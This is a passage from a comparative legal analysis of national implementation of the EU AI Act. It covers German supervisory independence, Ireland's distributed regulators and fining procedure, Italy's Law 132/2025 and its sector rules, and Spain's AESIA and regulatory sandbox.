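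On the other hand, "to what extent" can naturally include "not at all", and Article 99(8) sets no minimum. If legislators had wanted to force every government to fine its own ministries, they would probably have said so. A fine on a public body also mostly moves money from one public budget to another, so an order to switch off a system may deter officials more. The exemption is more likely than not to survive, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

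### Is the Network Agency independent enough?

The KI-MIG guarantees complete independence only to the chamber and has no comparable protection for the rest of the Network Agency, although Simmons & Simmons note that the agency's ordinary AI decisions can also affect fundamental rights. This breaches Article 70 on a strict reading, but on the looser and more likely reading the agency complies as long as nobody interferes with its decisions.

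The arrangement for taxes is harder to defend, even on the looser reading. If the Network Agency suspects that a federal tax authority is breaking the AI Act, it may use its enforcement powers only with the Finance Ministry's agreement. If the ministry does not agree by the agency's deadline, the case passes to the ministry. The tax authorities' own ministry can therefore take over an investigation into them by withholding consent.

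The chamber must meet the higher standard that Article 74(8) takes from the EU's directive on police data. Its three members are the Network Agency's president and two vice-presidents, who decide by majority. They may not seek or accept instructions, and agency staff answer only to them while working for the chamber. The chamber cannot review whether police met the legal conditions for a particular biometric search.

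In the Bundestag paper, the Bundesrat doubted that this satisfies the directive and warned that the Commission might take Germany to court. It asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities. According to the Bundestag's committee report, the opposition party Die Linke objected that the same people would run the agency and the chamber. The Greens wanted a separate, independent office like the one Germany has for the EU's Digital Services Act.

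The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber meets the conditions. It modelled the chamber on the panels that already decide the agency's regulatory cases. In the bill printed by the Bundestag, it also explained why it had not chosen the federal data protection commissioner. It argued that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation, and that two authorities would compete for scarce AI specialists and might interpret the Act differently. The KI Bundesverband's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), the AI industry association's comment on the draft, welcomed the chamber as a way to get uniform enforcement.

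These are good arguments for efficiency, but they do not show that the chamber is independent. The directive requires a supervisor to have its own public budget, whereas the chamber uses the Network Agency's money and staff. Its members also lead the agency, which lacks the same protection in its other AI work. The critics have the better case, although a separate budget and different members would fix most of the problem.

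### Can Germany "designate" a body it has just created?

Under Article 74(8), a supervisor other than the data protection authority must be "designated pursuant to the same conditions" as in the directive. Simmons & Simmons explain that this can be read to mean the supervisor must already exist. The KI-MIG created the chamber as a new body, so on this reading the chamber has no valid mandate, and anyone it acts against could challenge its decisions on that ground.

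Simmons & Simmons add that some other language versions are more open. The German version tells states to name another authority under the same conditions. All the language versions have equal force, and when they differ, EU courts look to the purpose of the rule. This rule is meant to keep governments from controlling those who supervise police AI, and when the supervisory authority was created has little to do with that. Article 70 also lets states establish new authorities or designate existing ones. The objection is therefore weak, and a court is more likely to examine the chamber's independence than the date Germany created it.

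### Sixteen more sets of authorities

Enforcement can differ within Germany as well as between member states. Each Land chooses who supervises its own public bodies and municipalities, which run most of the country's police forces, schools and courts. The chamber will supervise the federal police, but not the Bavarian or Berlin police. Because Article 74(8) covers police AI everywhere, each Land will also need a supervisor as independent as a data protection authority.

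Under a programme called KONSENS, one Land develops tax software that the tax offices of all 16 Länder then use. In the Bundestag paper, the Bundesrat warned that up to 16 authorities could each assess the same AI tool and reach different conclusions, although the country is supposed to apply its tax law uniformly. It proposed that the authority in the Land that built the tool should decide for all of them. It also wanted the Länder to be able to transfer supervision to the Network Agency by treaty. The government said it would examine both ideas, but neither is in the final law.

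The obstacle is partly that German constitutional law limits "mixed administration", in which federal and Land authorities share decisions. The government therefore concluded that the Network Agency cannot make binding decisions for a Land authority. It also saw serious constitutional objections to letting the agency supervise the Länder temporarily, for the first 12 months, while they built up their own authorities. Parliament instead added a federal-Länder committee in which the authorities can discuss real cases without binding one another.

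The Länder also face costs, which the government estimated at €33.1 million a year, including those of municipalities, plus a one-off cost of only €28,000. The Bundesrat called the one-off figure unrealistic. The bill put the Network Agency's staff, material and overhead costs at about €6.2 million a year. A Land that spends less on its supervisor will be spending less on checks of its own police and welfare offices.

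Companies can face the same problem, because Land authorities police many ordinary products. Procedures also differ between federal authorities. A company that appeals against a BaFin order must obey it in the meantime, but an appeal against a Network Agency order normally suspends the order unless the agency has required immediate compliance.

Simmons & Simmons criticise the lack of a binding way to resolve disagreements between the authorities. The European Data Protection Board provides one under the GDPR. An AI company that gets incompatible answers from two authorities in Germany can ask the coordination centre for help, but only a court can impose a single answer.

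German authorities have had the power to enforce the Act's prohibitions and transparency duties since August 2026. The chamber must send the Bundestag its first annual report, covering 2026, by 31 March 2027, before any high-risk duty applies. The government must complete a first review of the whole structure by the end of January 2028, when the authorities will have been enforcing the high-risk duties for about two months. A fuller review, which includes the authorities' funding and staff, is due by July 2029.

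## Ireland: many existing regulators and one coordinating office

Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and OpenAI all have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for many of their cross-border cases under the GDPR. It has been criticised for years in this role. Irish regulators will not have the same reach under the AI Act, because the Act has no one-stop-shop and the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Irish government wants both to supervise these companies and to keep them in Ireland. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for both AI and trade promotion, presented the country's implementing law as strengthening Ireland's position as a "digital regulatory hub" (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026*, 2026).

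Ireland divided enforcement of the AI Act among bodies that already regulate particular fields and created a new office to coordinate them. Germany instead made one regulator responsible for everything it did not assign to another body.

### Fifteen authorities

The government chose this "distributed model" in March 2025. The enterprise minister signed the first legal instrument, Statutory Instrument 366, that July, about a week before the EU deadline (Irish Statute Book, *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025*, 2025).

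In September the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) welcomed 15 "newly designated authorities", but the instrument did not cover them all. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for the Irish parliament (Lynch and Davis, 2026), lists nine market surveillance authorities under the instrument. The government had agreed to add five more, including the Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes, and the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The fifteenth body, the Minister for Transport, is a notifying authority. The government added further bodies only a year later, through the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, 2026).

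The implementing law is the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), named here after the Irish parliament that passed it. It gives the authorities different routes to a fine:

| Market surveillance authority | Who decides on a fine |
|---|---|
| Workplace Relations Commission, Health and Safety Authority, Health Products Regulatory Authority, Health Service Executive, National Transport Authority, Marine Survey Office, and the regulators for communications, railways and utilities | An independent adjudicator |
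| Data Protection Commission, Coimisiún na Meán | An adjudicator, once the minister activates their powers |
| Competition and Consumer Protection Commission | The commission itself |
| Central Bank of Ireland | The bank, under its existing sanctions procedure |

The enterprise minister is the fourteenth market surveillance authority but appears to have no route to a fine.

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the law into force on 31 July, except for the two entries that let the Data Protection Commission and Coimisiún na Meán send cases to an adjudicator. Until the minister brings those entries into force, neither body can seek a fine under the AI Act. This limit matters most for the Data Protection Commission, which supervises high-risk AI used in policing, border control, justice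 and elections. It can still order an offender to withdraw a prohibited system.

Ireland chose its data protection authority to supervise police AI, so it avoids Germany's dispute over whether that supervisor is independent enough. Some of its other choices are more open to challenge. The enterprise minister is a politician whose job includes attracting companies, and the Marine Survey Office is part of the Department of Transport. Both are probably acceptable on the looser reading of Article 70. The Health Service Executive runs the public health service, so it might have to investigate AI in its own hospitals, which would be hard to reconcile with the duty to be impartial.

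### The law and the coordinating office

Ireland missed the EU deadline for penalty rules by almost a year and then legislated in about a month. The government published the bill on 19 June 2026. The lower house passed it on 30 June, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026), and the president signed it on 21 July. Another law firm, Matheson (2026), notes that parliament made no amendments. Lynch and Davis noted that, on the eve of the first debate, the committee that had held hearings on the plans had still not published its report.

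The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on 8 July, too late for the Irish text to reflect it. For example, the Irish law is drafted as if equality and other rights bodies ask companies for documents directly, but the amended AI Act requires them to go through the market surveillance authority. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment promised further legislation for the autumn, including changes to reflect the Omnibus.

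The coordinating body is Oifig IS na hÉireann, the AI Office of Ireland. It was established on 31 July under the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Establishment Day) Order 2026* (2026). Its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, previously worked at the Medical Council, which regulates doctors. The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reported the appointment of the office's chairwoman and board on 5 August.

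The Irish office is the single point of contact. It must keep a register of prohibited practices and serious incidents, and it is responsible for setting up the national sandbox. It also gives the authorities access to technical and legal experts, supports their joint investigations and encourages them to apply the AI Act consistently. It cannot overrule them or take over their cases.

The minister can order the office in writing to follow government policy on AI. This power does not cover the office's work coordinating authorities, sharing information between them and arranging expertise, or anything concerning adjudication and fines. But the office must "have regard to" government policy in everything it does.

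### From inspection to fine

Lynch and Davis describe the procedure that most of the authorities must follow:

1. An authorised officer investigates. Officers can search business premises, seize material and obtain an AI product under a false identity. To enter a home, they need consent or a court warrant.
2. The officer can order a correction at once. A contravention notice tells a company to remedy a breach of certain high-risk or transparency duties. A prohibition notice can remove a banned or dangerous system from the market. The company can appeal to the District Court, but a prohibition notice can apply in the meantime.
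3. To seek a fine, the officer serves a notice of suspected non-compliance and considers the company's reply. If the suspicion remains and the authority consents, the officer refers the case to the Irish AI Office, which assigns an adjudicator.
4. The adjudicator takes written submissions, can hold a hearing if the parties dispute the facts, and decides on the balance of probabilities. For a breach that Article 99 lists, the adjudicator also sets the fine.
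5. The authority has 14 working days to adopt the finding. It can decline if it is not satisfied that there was a breach, and the case then ends.
6. The company has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. If it does not appeal, the authority must ask the court to confirm the finding.

A company fined by an Irish regulator owes nothing until the High Court confirms the fine, even if the company accepts it, whereas a German regulator's fine stands unless the company contests it. Ireland probably requires court confirmation because its constitution largely reserves the administration of justice to the courts.

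When nobody appeals, the court must accept the adjudicator's findings of fact, and it normally confirms the decision unless it finds a fundamental and manifest error of law or a clearly excessive fine. It can lower an excessive fine but cannot raise one that is too low. The periods for submissions, adoption and appeal can add up to about three months, not counting the adjudicator's work and the wait for a court date.

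The AI Act's ceilings apply to companies, but a public body pays at most €1 million. In Germany it would pay nothing.

Ireland, like Germany, has no fine for ignoring the duty to support AI literacy. It also has no equivalent of Germany's €50,000 fine for failing to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. However, an officer can serve a contravention notice on a deployer that does not report the results, and a company that ignores the notice without a reasonable excuse commits a crime.

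Refusing to give an authority the documentation or source code of a high-risk system is also a crime. The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a "class A" fine of €5,000. The fine is trivial for a large provider, but managers who approved the refusal could be personally liable. Obstructing an officer carries heavier penalties of up to €250,000 and five years in prison.

### A hiring tool that breaks two sets of rules

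Suppose that in 2028 a Dublin retailer screens job applicants with a tool from a software firm in Cork, which built it on another company's model. The tool marks down people with long gaps in their careers, which puts women and disabled applicants at a disadvantage. The retailer has also fed it applicants' social media posts without any legal ground for doing so. At least three Irish bodies could become involved:

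| Body | Law | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace Relations Commission | AI Act | Investigate the firm's testing and data and the retailer's oversight; seek fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Workplace Relations Commission | Employment Equality Acts | Hear a rejected applicant's complaint and award compensation |
| Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Order the retailer to stop using the data; fine it up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
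| Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission | AI Act and equality law | Obtain documents through the Workplace Relations Commission, ask it to test the tool, and support an applicant's case |

The Data Protection Commission could not pursue its own AI Act case over the hiring tool, because it is a market surveillance authority only for the fields in Article 74(8). But as one of Ireland's nine fundamental rights bodies, it could ask for the tool's documents and for a test. The Workplace Relations Commission would have to consider a request for a test and say what it intended to do, but the Irish law does not require it to agree.

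The Workplace Relations Commission has a role in enforcing the ban on AI that infers the emotions of workers and job applicants. In August 2026, it was still waiting for further legislation to give it enforcement powers, although its entry in the Irish Act was in force. It will also have to keep investigation and adjudication separate, because its inspectors could be investigating a tool while its adjudication officers hear a claim against an employer that uses it. An applicant who brings such a claim may have to wait for evidence, because nobody may rely on information from the AI Act investigation in most court proceedings until the High Court confirms a finding.

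The Workplace Relations Commission could conclude that the tool complies with the AI Act while the Data Protection Commission orders the retailer to switch it off. Both decisions could stand because the two regulators apply different laws, and the retailer would have to obey the stricter one. The regulators might also disagree on a question that matters under both laws, such as whether recruiters really reviewed the tool's rankings. The Irish AI Office could bring them together, and they could sign a cooperation agreement, but neither would have to accept the other's finding.

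Only the courts could settle the question, and the cases would reach them separately. An AI Act finding goes to the High Court, a discrimination ruling goes to the Labour Court, and an appeal against the Data Protection Commission goes to the Circuit Court or the High Court. If the retailer had already paid a GDPR fine for the same conduct, the AI Act adjudicator would have to take that fine into account.

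### Sector knowledge and scattered expertise

The Irish Times (2026) headlined an editorial on the model "Ireland is spreading the burden widely". The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment defends the model as a way to use regulators' existing experience. The Health Products Regulatory Authority knows how manufacturers test medical devices, and the Workplace Relations Commission knows how to recognise discrimination in hiring. This partly answers the worry that product inspectors have no method for testing a recruitment tool for unfairness. Existing bodies also have inspectors, legal staff and industry contacts, which a new agency would need years to build.

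Ireland's model is also less unusual than one might expect from the number of authorities, because Germany too leaves products and finance largely to their existing regulators. The main difference is that Germany gives the Network Agency most of the supervision of how companies use AI in fields such as hiring.

The main drawback is that every authority needs people who understand AI. Lynch and Davis suggest that the Irish office's role in arranging expertise may be meant to satisfy Article 70. A shared pool of experts makes sense in a small country, but on its own it probably cannot meet that article's requirement for permanent qualified staff. An authority without its own specialists may also not recognize when it needs one.

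Each regulator will also have to balance AI supervision against its existing duties. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that complaints to the Workplace Relations Commission rose by 44% in 2025, while its inspections fell slightly. Under that pressure, the Commission is likely to examine hiring tools only after someone complains, and rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them.

Germany's government estimated what its system would cost, but Lynch and Davis noted that no analysis of the Irish bill's impact appeared to be public when parliament began debating it. The law sets no headcount for the new office, which can hire as many people as it considers appropriate if two ministers agree.

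Dividing supervision among 14 authorities is more likely to produce uneven scrutiny than uneven fines. Eleven of them are meant to use the same pool of adjudicators, who must consider relevant earlier findings that the High Court has confirmed. Any new fine then goes to that court. No comparable check applies to the decision to open a case. If one regulator inspects dozens of medical devices and another never looks at a hiring tool, the Irish AI Office can help and encourage but cannot order an inspection.

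Like Ireland, Finland divides supervision among existing authorities. Its Act 1377/2025 took effect at the start of 2026, seven months before Ireland's. The coordinator, the transport and communications agency Traficom, also supervises some AI systems itself, so it has enforcement experience that the Irish office will lack. As in Ireland, the investigating authority does not decide the largest fines, but in Finland a standing sanctions board does. Because the board sees all the big cases, it should find it easier to keep fines consistent than Irish adjudicators assigned one case at a time.

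## Italy: government agencies as supervisors and extra rules for sectors

Italy's Law 132/2025 has been in force since 10 October 2025. The political scientist Bokszczanin-Gołaś describes it as the EU's first comprehensive national law implementing the AI Act. Unlike Germany's law, which added no duties for companies, Italy's also regulates how doctors, employers, lawyers, officials and judges use AI. It named the supervisors but left their powers and the fines to later decrees, so although Italy legislated first, its main supervisor got its powers almost three months after the German and Irish ones.

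### Three layers in one law

The official text, in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), has 28 articles. They fall into three layers:

- **Implementing the AI Act:** Article 20 names the national authorities, and Article 24 authorises the government to set their powers and the penalties by decree.
- **Matters outside the Act:** the law changes criminal and copyright law and allows up to €1 billion of public investment in AI, cybersecurity and related technology companies. It also sends lawsuits about how an AI system works to a full court instead of a justice of the peace.
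- **Possible overlaps with the Act:** most of these are the rules for particular sectors.

Under Article 3(5), the Italian law creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. Yet other articles add duties that the Act does not contain, such as a lawyer's duty to inform clients about AI tools. A court could reconcile the two by reading Article 3(5) as covering only the companies that make AI, not the professionals who use it. That reading is strained, because a lawyer who uses an AI tool at work is a deployer under the Act. But applying Article 3(5) to professionals as well would leave several sector rules with no effect.

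### Health care

Article 7 gives patients a right to information about the use of AI. AI may support prevention, diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but a doctor always makes the decision. AI may not determine access to care on discriminatory grounds. The systems must be reliable and must be regularly checked and updated.

The AI Act will cover part of this right from December 2027, when deployers of Annex III systems must inform people if such a system makes or helps make a decision about them. These systems include software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The Italian right goes further because much diagnostic software is high-risk only as a medical device under Annex I, where the AI Act's duty does not apply. The EU law scholar Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, argued that the draft's even broader duty to inform patients exceeded both the AI Act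 and the GDPR.

The rule about doctors has a stronger legal basis, because the EU treaties leave the delivery of medical care to the member states. The requirement that systems be reliable looks redundant for medical devices, since EU product law already imposes it.

Article 8 deals mainly with data protection. Public and non-profit bodies, and private health companies that join their projects, can reuse patient data for AI research without asking for consent again, if they remove direct identifiers. They must notify the data protection authority, the Garante, and can start after 30 days unless it blocks them. The GDPR lets member states make rules of this kind for research and important public interests, so Italy's discretion here comes from the GDPR rather than the AI Act.

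### Work and the professions

Employers must inform workers about AI in the cases set out in a 1997 decree, and may not use AI to discriminate. These rules add little, and the AI Act expressly allows national rules that favour workers.

The same permission should cover a stronger protection that followed in 2026. Fotina, in *Artificial intelligence and work*, reported that a draft decree would make automated decisions at work invalid. *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), by the technology company noze, describes automated dismissals as void under the version the cabinet finally approved. The GDPR already restricts decisions made by software alone, but it has exceptions and does not itself reinstate anyone. A worker dismissed by an algorithm could therefore have a stronger claim in Italy than in another member state.

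Article 13 applies to the "intellectual professions", which include lawyers, accountants and architects. They may use AI only for supporting tasks, and human intellectual work must predominate. They must also give clients clear and complete information about the AI systems they use.

The AI Act treats most of what a lawyer does with AI, such as summarising a contract, as minimal-risk. Italy can argue that it is regulating the professions, which is largely a national matter, and the duty to inform clients fits that argument well. The rule limiting AI to supporting tasks is harder to defend because it restricts a use that the Act leaves unrestricted. A lawyer in Milan who lets AI draft most of a routine contract may be breaking Italian law, while a lawyer in Munich who does the same would not breach Germany's implementing law.

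### Public offices and courts

Under Article 14 of the Italian law, public bodies may use AI to support their decisions, but the official in charge remains solely responsible. People must be able to find out how the AI works, and its use must be traceable. The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, whereas the Italian rule covers any AI system a public body uses.

Article 15 reserves for judges all decisions on interpreting the law, weighing evidence and issuing rulings. Until the AI Act takes full effect, the justice ministry must also authorise any testing or use of AI in the ordinary courts. The Act classes AI that helps judges to research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, but does not prohibit it. The authorisation requirement also covers tools that the Act barely regulates, such as software that transcribes hearings.

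Both articles mostly concern how the state runs its own offices. They are easier to defend than the rule for private professionals, because a government that declines to buy a transcription tool for its courts does not restrict anyone else's use of it.

### Children under 14

Article 4 requires a parent's consent for a child under 14 to access AI technologies and for the related processing of the child's data. From 14, children can consent to the data processing themselves if the information about it is easy to find and understand.

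The part of this rule on data falls under the GDPR, which lets states choose an age between 13 and 16 for consent to online services. The part on access has no equivalent in the GDPR or the AI Act. Italy could present it as a rule about parental responsibility, which is a national matter. But its literal wording covers a spelling app or a video game with AI opponents, and a company might call that an unauthorised restriction on AI. The law prescribes no method of checking ages and no penalty. The Garante can still enforce the part on data, and it cited missing age checks when it acted against ChatGPT in 2023.

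### The deepfake offence

Article 26 adds a new crime to the penal code, Article 612-quater, with a sentence of one to five years in prison. A prosecutor must prove that the accused:

- passed on, published or otherwise spread images, videos or voices that someone had falsified or altered with AI
- did so without the consent of the person concerned
- caused that person unjust harm

The material must also be capable of deceiving people into thinking it is genuine. The victim normally has to file a complaint, but prosecutors can act without one if, for example, the victim is a child who lacks legal capacity or a public authority targeted because of its work.

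Italy's deepfake crime is ordinary criminal law, which the AI Act leaves to the states. The Act's new ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes, which Tremolada's *Ai Act, cosa è cambiato dal 2 dicembre?* (2026) covers, targets the AI systems instead. The Italian crime is wider because it includes a cloned voice or a fake video of a politician taking a bribe, but narrower because it excludes making a fake nude and showing it to nobody. Clearly labelling an image as artificial, which the Act often requires, might also be a defence, because a labelled image is less likely to deceive.

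Italy also raised the penalties for some existing crimes when the offender uses AI. Market manipulation using AI, for example, now carries two to seven years in prison. For crimes in general, the use of AI can be an aggravating factor if it served as an insidious means, hindered the victim's defence or made the consequences worse.

### What the Commission objected to

EU Directive 2015/1535 requires member states to send the Commission their draft technical rules, including rules for online services, and to wait at least three months before adopting them. The Commission can respond with a "detailed opinion", a formal warning that a draft may conflict with EU law. Italy sent its bill on 2 August 2024 and received a detailed opinion on 4 November. *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (Agrati, 2025) reports that the Commission warned that ignoring the opinion could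 lead to infringement proceedings.

Parliament then changed the bill:

| Subject | Draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made broadcasts and videos | An "IA" label at the start and end; a way for people uploading videos to declare AI use | Deleted |
| Public purchasing | Preference for suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italian data centres | Buyers may prefer suppliers that keep "strategic" data, and their back-up arrangements, in Italian data centres |
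| Definition of AI models | Broader than the Act's | The Act's definition |
| Patients | Information on the benefits of AI and the logic of its decisions | Information on the use of AI |
| Professions | AI "permitted" only for supporting tasks | AI "aimed" only at supporting tasks |
| Courts | AI only for organising work and for legal research | No list of uses, but judges take every decision |

Burelli and Agrati describe an opinion on the first two subjects, the only ones Italy had notified as technical rules. The journal article *Sugli inviti rivolti dalla Commissione europea all'Italia* also reports requests to change the rules on health, the professions and justice.

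Deleting the labelling rule removed the clearest conflict with the AI Act, because Article 50 already covers labels. The final law still favours Italian data centres and now mentions back-ups as well, although members of parliament had proposed extending the preference to data centres anywhere in the EU. Agrati thinks even an optional preference invites public buyers to discriminate. The new wording for the professions makes little practical difference because it keeps the word "only".

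### When gold-plating is unlawful

Burelli argues that if the AI Act harmonises the rules completely, any stricter national duty is unlawful gold-plating. She accepts that this premise is debatable, because the Act leaves states considerable discretion. She also objects to national rules that merely repeat the Act. Since a 1973 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice has not allowed states to reproduce a regulation in a way that hides its EU origin. People might otherwise think the duty is a national one that their parliament could change and their courts could interpret alone.

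*Sugli inviti* defends Italy by distinguishing between operating an AI system and using its output. It argues that the EU can regulate operation but has no general power over the use of output, so Italy may decide what a judge or doctor does with an AI system's answer. This argument supports the rule that judges must take every decision. It is weaker for the professions, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot for a draft is operating the system as well as using its output. The AI Act also regulates some uses of output directly, and it can apply to foreign deployers because their system's output is used in the EU.

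Unlawful additions can still have effects for years. Agrati expects officials to apply the Italian rule first, because it is easier to consult and they cannot ask the EU's Court of Justice for a ruling. Somebody then has to go to court to correct them. A software firm selling to accountants across Europe is more likely to write a special notice for its Italian customers than to pay for that lawsuit.

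### Two agencies under the prime minister

Law 132 makes the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) the general market surveillance authority and single point of contact. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) is the notifying authority and also promotes AI. The two agencies will jointly run the national sandbox. Three existing regulators supervise AI in finance: the Bank of Italy, CONSOB for securities markets and IVASS for insurance.

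Two provisions of the law may explain why the government chose these agencies. Article 3(6) treats cybersecurity as an "essential precondition" for protecting rights, and Article 27 allows almost no new spending, which made it difficult to create a new authority. ACN knows how to investigate cyberattacks, but its expertise in judging whether a recruitment tool disadvantages women is less obvious.

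The civil society groups Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes opposed the choice in *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025), arguing that both agencies carry out government policy and that their leaders' appointments depend on the prime minister's office. They called for a new independent notifying authority and wanted the competition authority to handle market surveillance. Three opposition senators introduced a bill for an independent AI authority. The Garante, which is already independent of the government, had put itself forward in March 2024.

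The groups also report that the Commission, in its opinion, reminded Italy of the independence standard in the EU's directive on police data. They take this to mean that no government agency can be a supervisor. But the AI Act applies that standard only to sensitive fields such as policing, and the looser reading of Article 70 would allow government agencies to supervise other fields.

The government kept both agencies but made a concession on the sensitive fields. The Garante reviewed the draft decree on the authorities' powers in its *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026). According to *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, on the legal website Studio Cataldi, the final decree has the Garante supervise AI in the fields that require the higher standard. This answers the strongest legal objection more convincingly than Germany's chamber does.

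Article 23 can also give ACN a conflict of interest, because ACN has representatives on the governing bodies of the venture capital funds that will invest the €1 billion. For example, a customer might complain to ACN that a Turin start-up's chatbot does not identify itself as AI. If one of the funds owned part of the start-up, ACN would have to investigate a company in which it helps to manage the state's investment. Article 23 sets no procedure for such conflicts. Even on the looser reading, Article 70 requires impartiality, so ACN would at least have to keep its investigators separate from its fund representatives.

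Another weakness is that the agencies must do their new work with existing staff and budgets, and Law 132 imposed the same limit on the decrees. Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a paper by the opposition Democratic Party, criticised the bill's lack of resources. Unless ACN already had specialists to spare, the limit is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirement of adequate funding and staff.

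### The decrees on powers and liability

Parliament gave the government 12 months to write the decrees. The cabinet approved drafts on 10 June 2026, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm (2026), and final versions on 4 August. Legislative Decree 179/2026, on the authorities' powers and penalties, is dated 7 October, three days before the deadline, and took effect on 23 October.

Article 24 of Law 132 required the decree to give the authorities all the Act's powers to supervise, inspect and punish, including unannounced inspections and checks on real-world tests. Fines must stay within the Act's ceilings. For the first year of Law 132, Italy therefore had a named supervisor that could not fine a company for a prohibited practice. Italian law generally bars administrative penalties for conduct that ended before the penalty rule took effect, so ACN probably cannot punish earlier breaches.

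Law 132 sets no fine for breaking several of its sector rules. For example, a client whose lawyer conceals the use of AI may have to complain to the bar or sue.

The other decree, 160/2026, has applied since 30 September. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that the decree allows live biometric identification with a judicial authority's approval, so Italy has used the option in Article 5 of the AI Act.

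Under the decree, courts in civil cases presume that a breach caused the damage. The Commission proposed a similar presumption for the whole EU but withdrew the proposal in 2025. An injured person in Italy may therefore win a claim that would fail for lack of proof in another member state, even if regulators in both countries treat the company identically.

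## Spain: a dedicated agency and an early sandbox

Unlike Italy, which gave AI supervision to existing agencies, Spain created a new one, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), almost a year before the AI Act entered into force. The government approved its statute in August 2023, in a decree published in the official gazette, the BOE (2023). That November, Royal Decree 817/2023 set up the EU's first regulatory sandbox for the Act's rules. The sandbox had finished its work by June 2026, but Spain's implementing law was still a bill in August 2026, when the German and Irish laws had just taken effect.

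### Can the agency impose fines?

El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reports that AESIA has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, when the Act's chapter on penalties began to apply. The government takes a different view. In the preamble to its bill, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), it explains that only a statute can define offences, grade the penalties and give an authority the power to impose them.

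The government's view is more convincing, because Article 99 leaves the penalty rules to each member state and a decree on an agency's internal organisation is not a statute. If AESIA fined a company before the bill became law, the company would have strong grounds to appeal.

### Twelve systems from 44 applications

Spain wrote the sandbox decree before the AI Act was final, so it used the draft Act's requirements. AI providers and users could apply if they were resident in Spain or had a permanent establishment there. The only call for applications, for high-risk systems, closed on 30 January 2025. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025) lists the 12 systems that the digital ministry chose from 44 applications:

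| Field | Systems |
|---|---|
| Essential services | Credit scoring from bank transactions; transcription of calls to Galicia's emergency line |
| Biometrics | Age checks at vending machines; facial recognition in crowds |
| Employment | Ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs; matching of freelancers with projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Detection of incidents in transport networks; cybersecurity for electricity distribution |
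| Machinery | An Airbus assistant that answers operators' questions about their instructions |
| Medical devices | A platform for sleep problems; automated phone calls that monitor patients |
| In vitro diagnostics | Assessment of the risk of metabolic disease from clinical and genetic data |

The ministry wanted a variety of systems to learn how the rules would work in different fields. Innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of an applicant's score, according to Ahern (2025) in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, adds that the Spanish data protection agency and the medicines regulator also took part in the sandbox.

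The programme began in April 2025 and had three phases. Participants received training and advice on their duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally got help with compliance. A group of technical advisers answered their questions. Eleven of the 12 systems completed the programme, and their developers received diplomas at a closing event on 12 June 2026, according to the ministry's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

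Other companies benefit mainly from the technical guides that came out of the sandbox. The ministry (2025) announced their publication that December. The guides explain how to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and an introductory volume, AESIA's *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA*, works through hypothetical examples. The ministry offers them as a practical reference until the European standards are ready and hopes they will influence those standards.

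AESIA (2025) promised to update the guides once the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which changed what counts as high-risk. For example, AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance is no longer a safety component. The Airbus assistant may therefore not be high-risk, unless a wrong answer could endanger somebody.

### What a company gains in law

The Spanish sandbox closed about seven weeks before the Act's own sandbox provisions took effect on 2 August 2026. Its 11 graduates probably cannot claim the legal benefits that Article 57 gives participants in sandboxes set up under the Act, although an authority can still give weight to their work.

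The authority running the sandbox must give a participant, on request, written proof of the activities it has successfully completed. It must also write an exit report on the activities, results and lessons learned. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take both documents "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". This helps a medical device company that needs a notified body's approval. The maker of a hiring tool certifies its own product, so it has no outside assessment to speed up, and the report is mostly useful to it as evidence if an authority later investigates.

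Sandbox participants are exempt from fines under the AI Act if they keep to the plan and terms and follow guidance in good faith. If another regulator has taken an active part and given guidance on its own law, they are also exempt from fines under that law. This second exemption could matter more than the first. For example, a start-up that trains a model on patient records may worry more about the GDPR than the AI Act.

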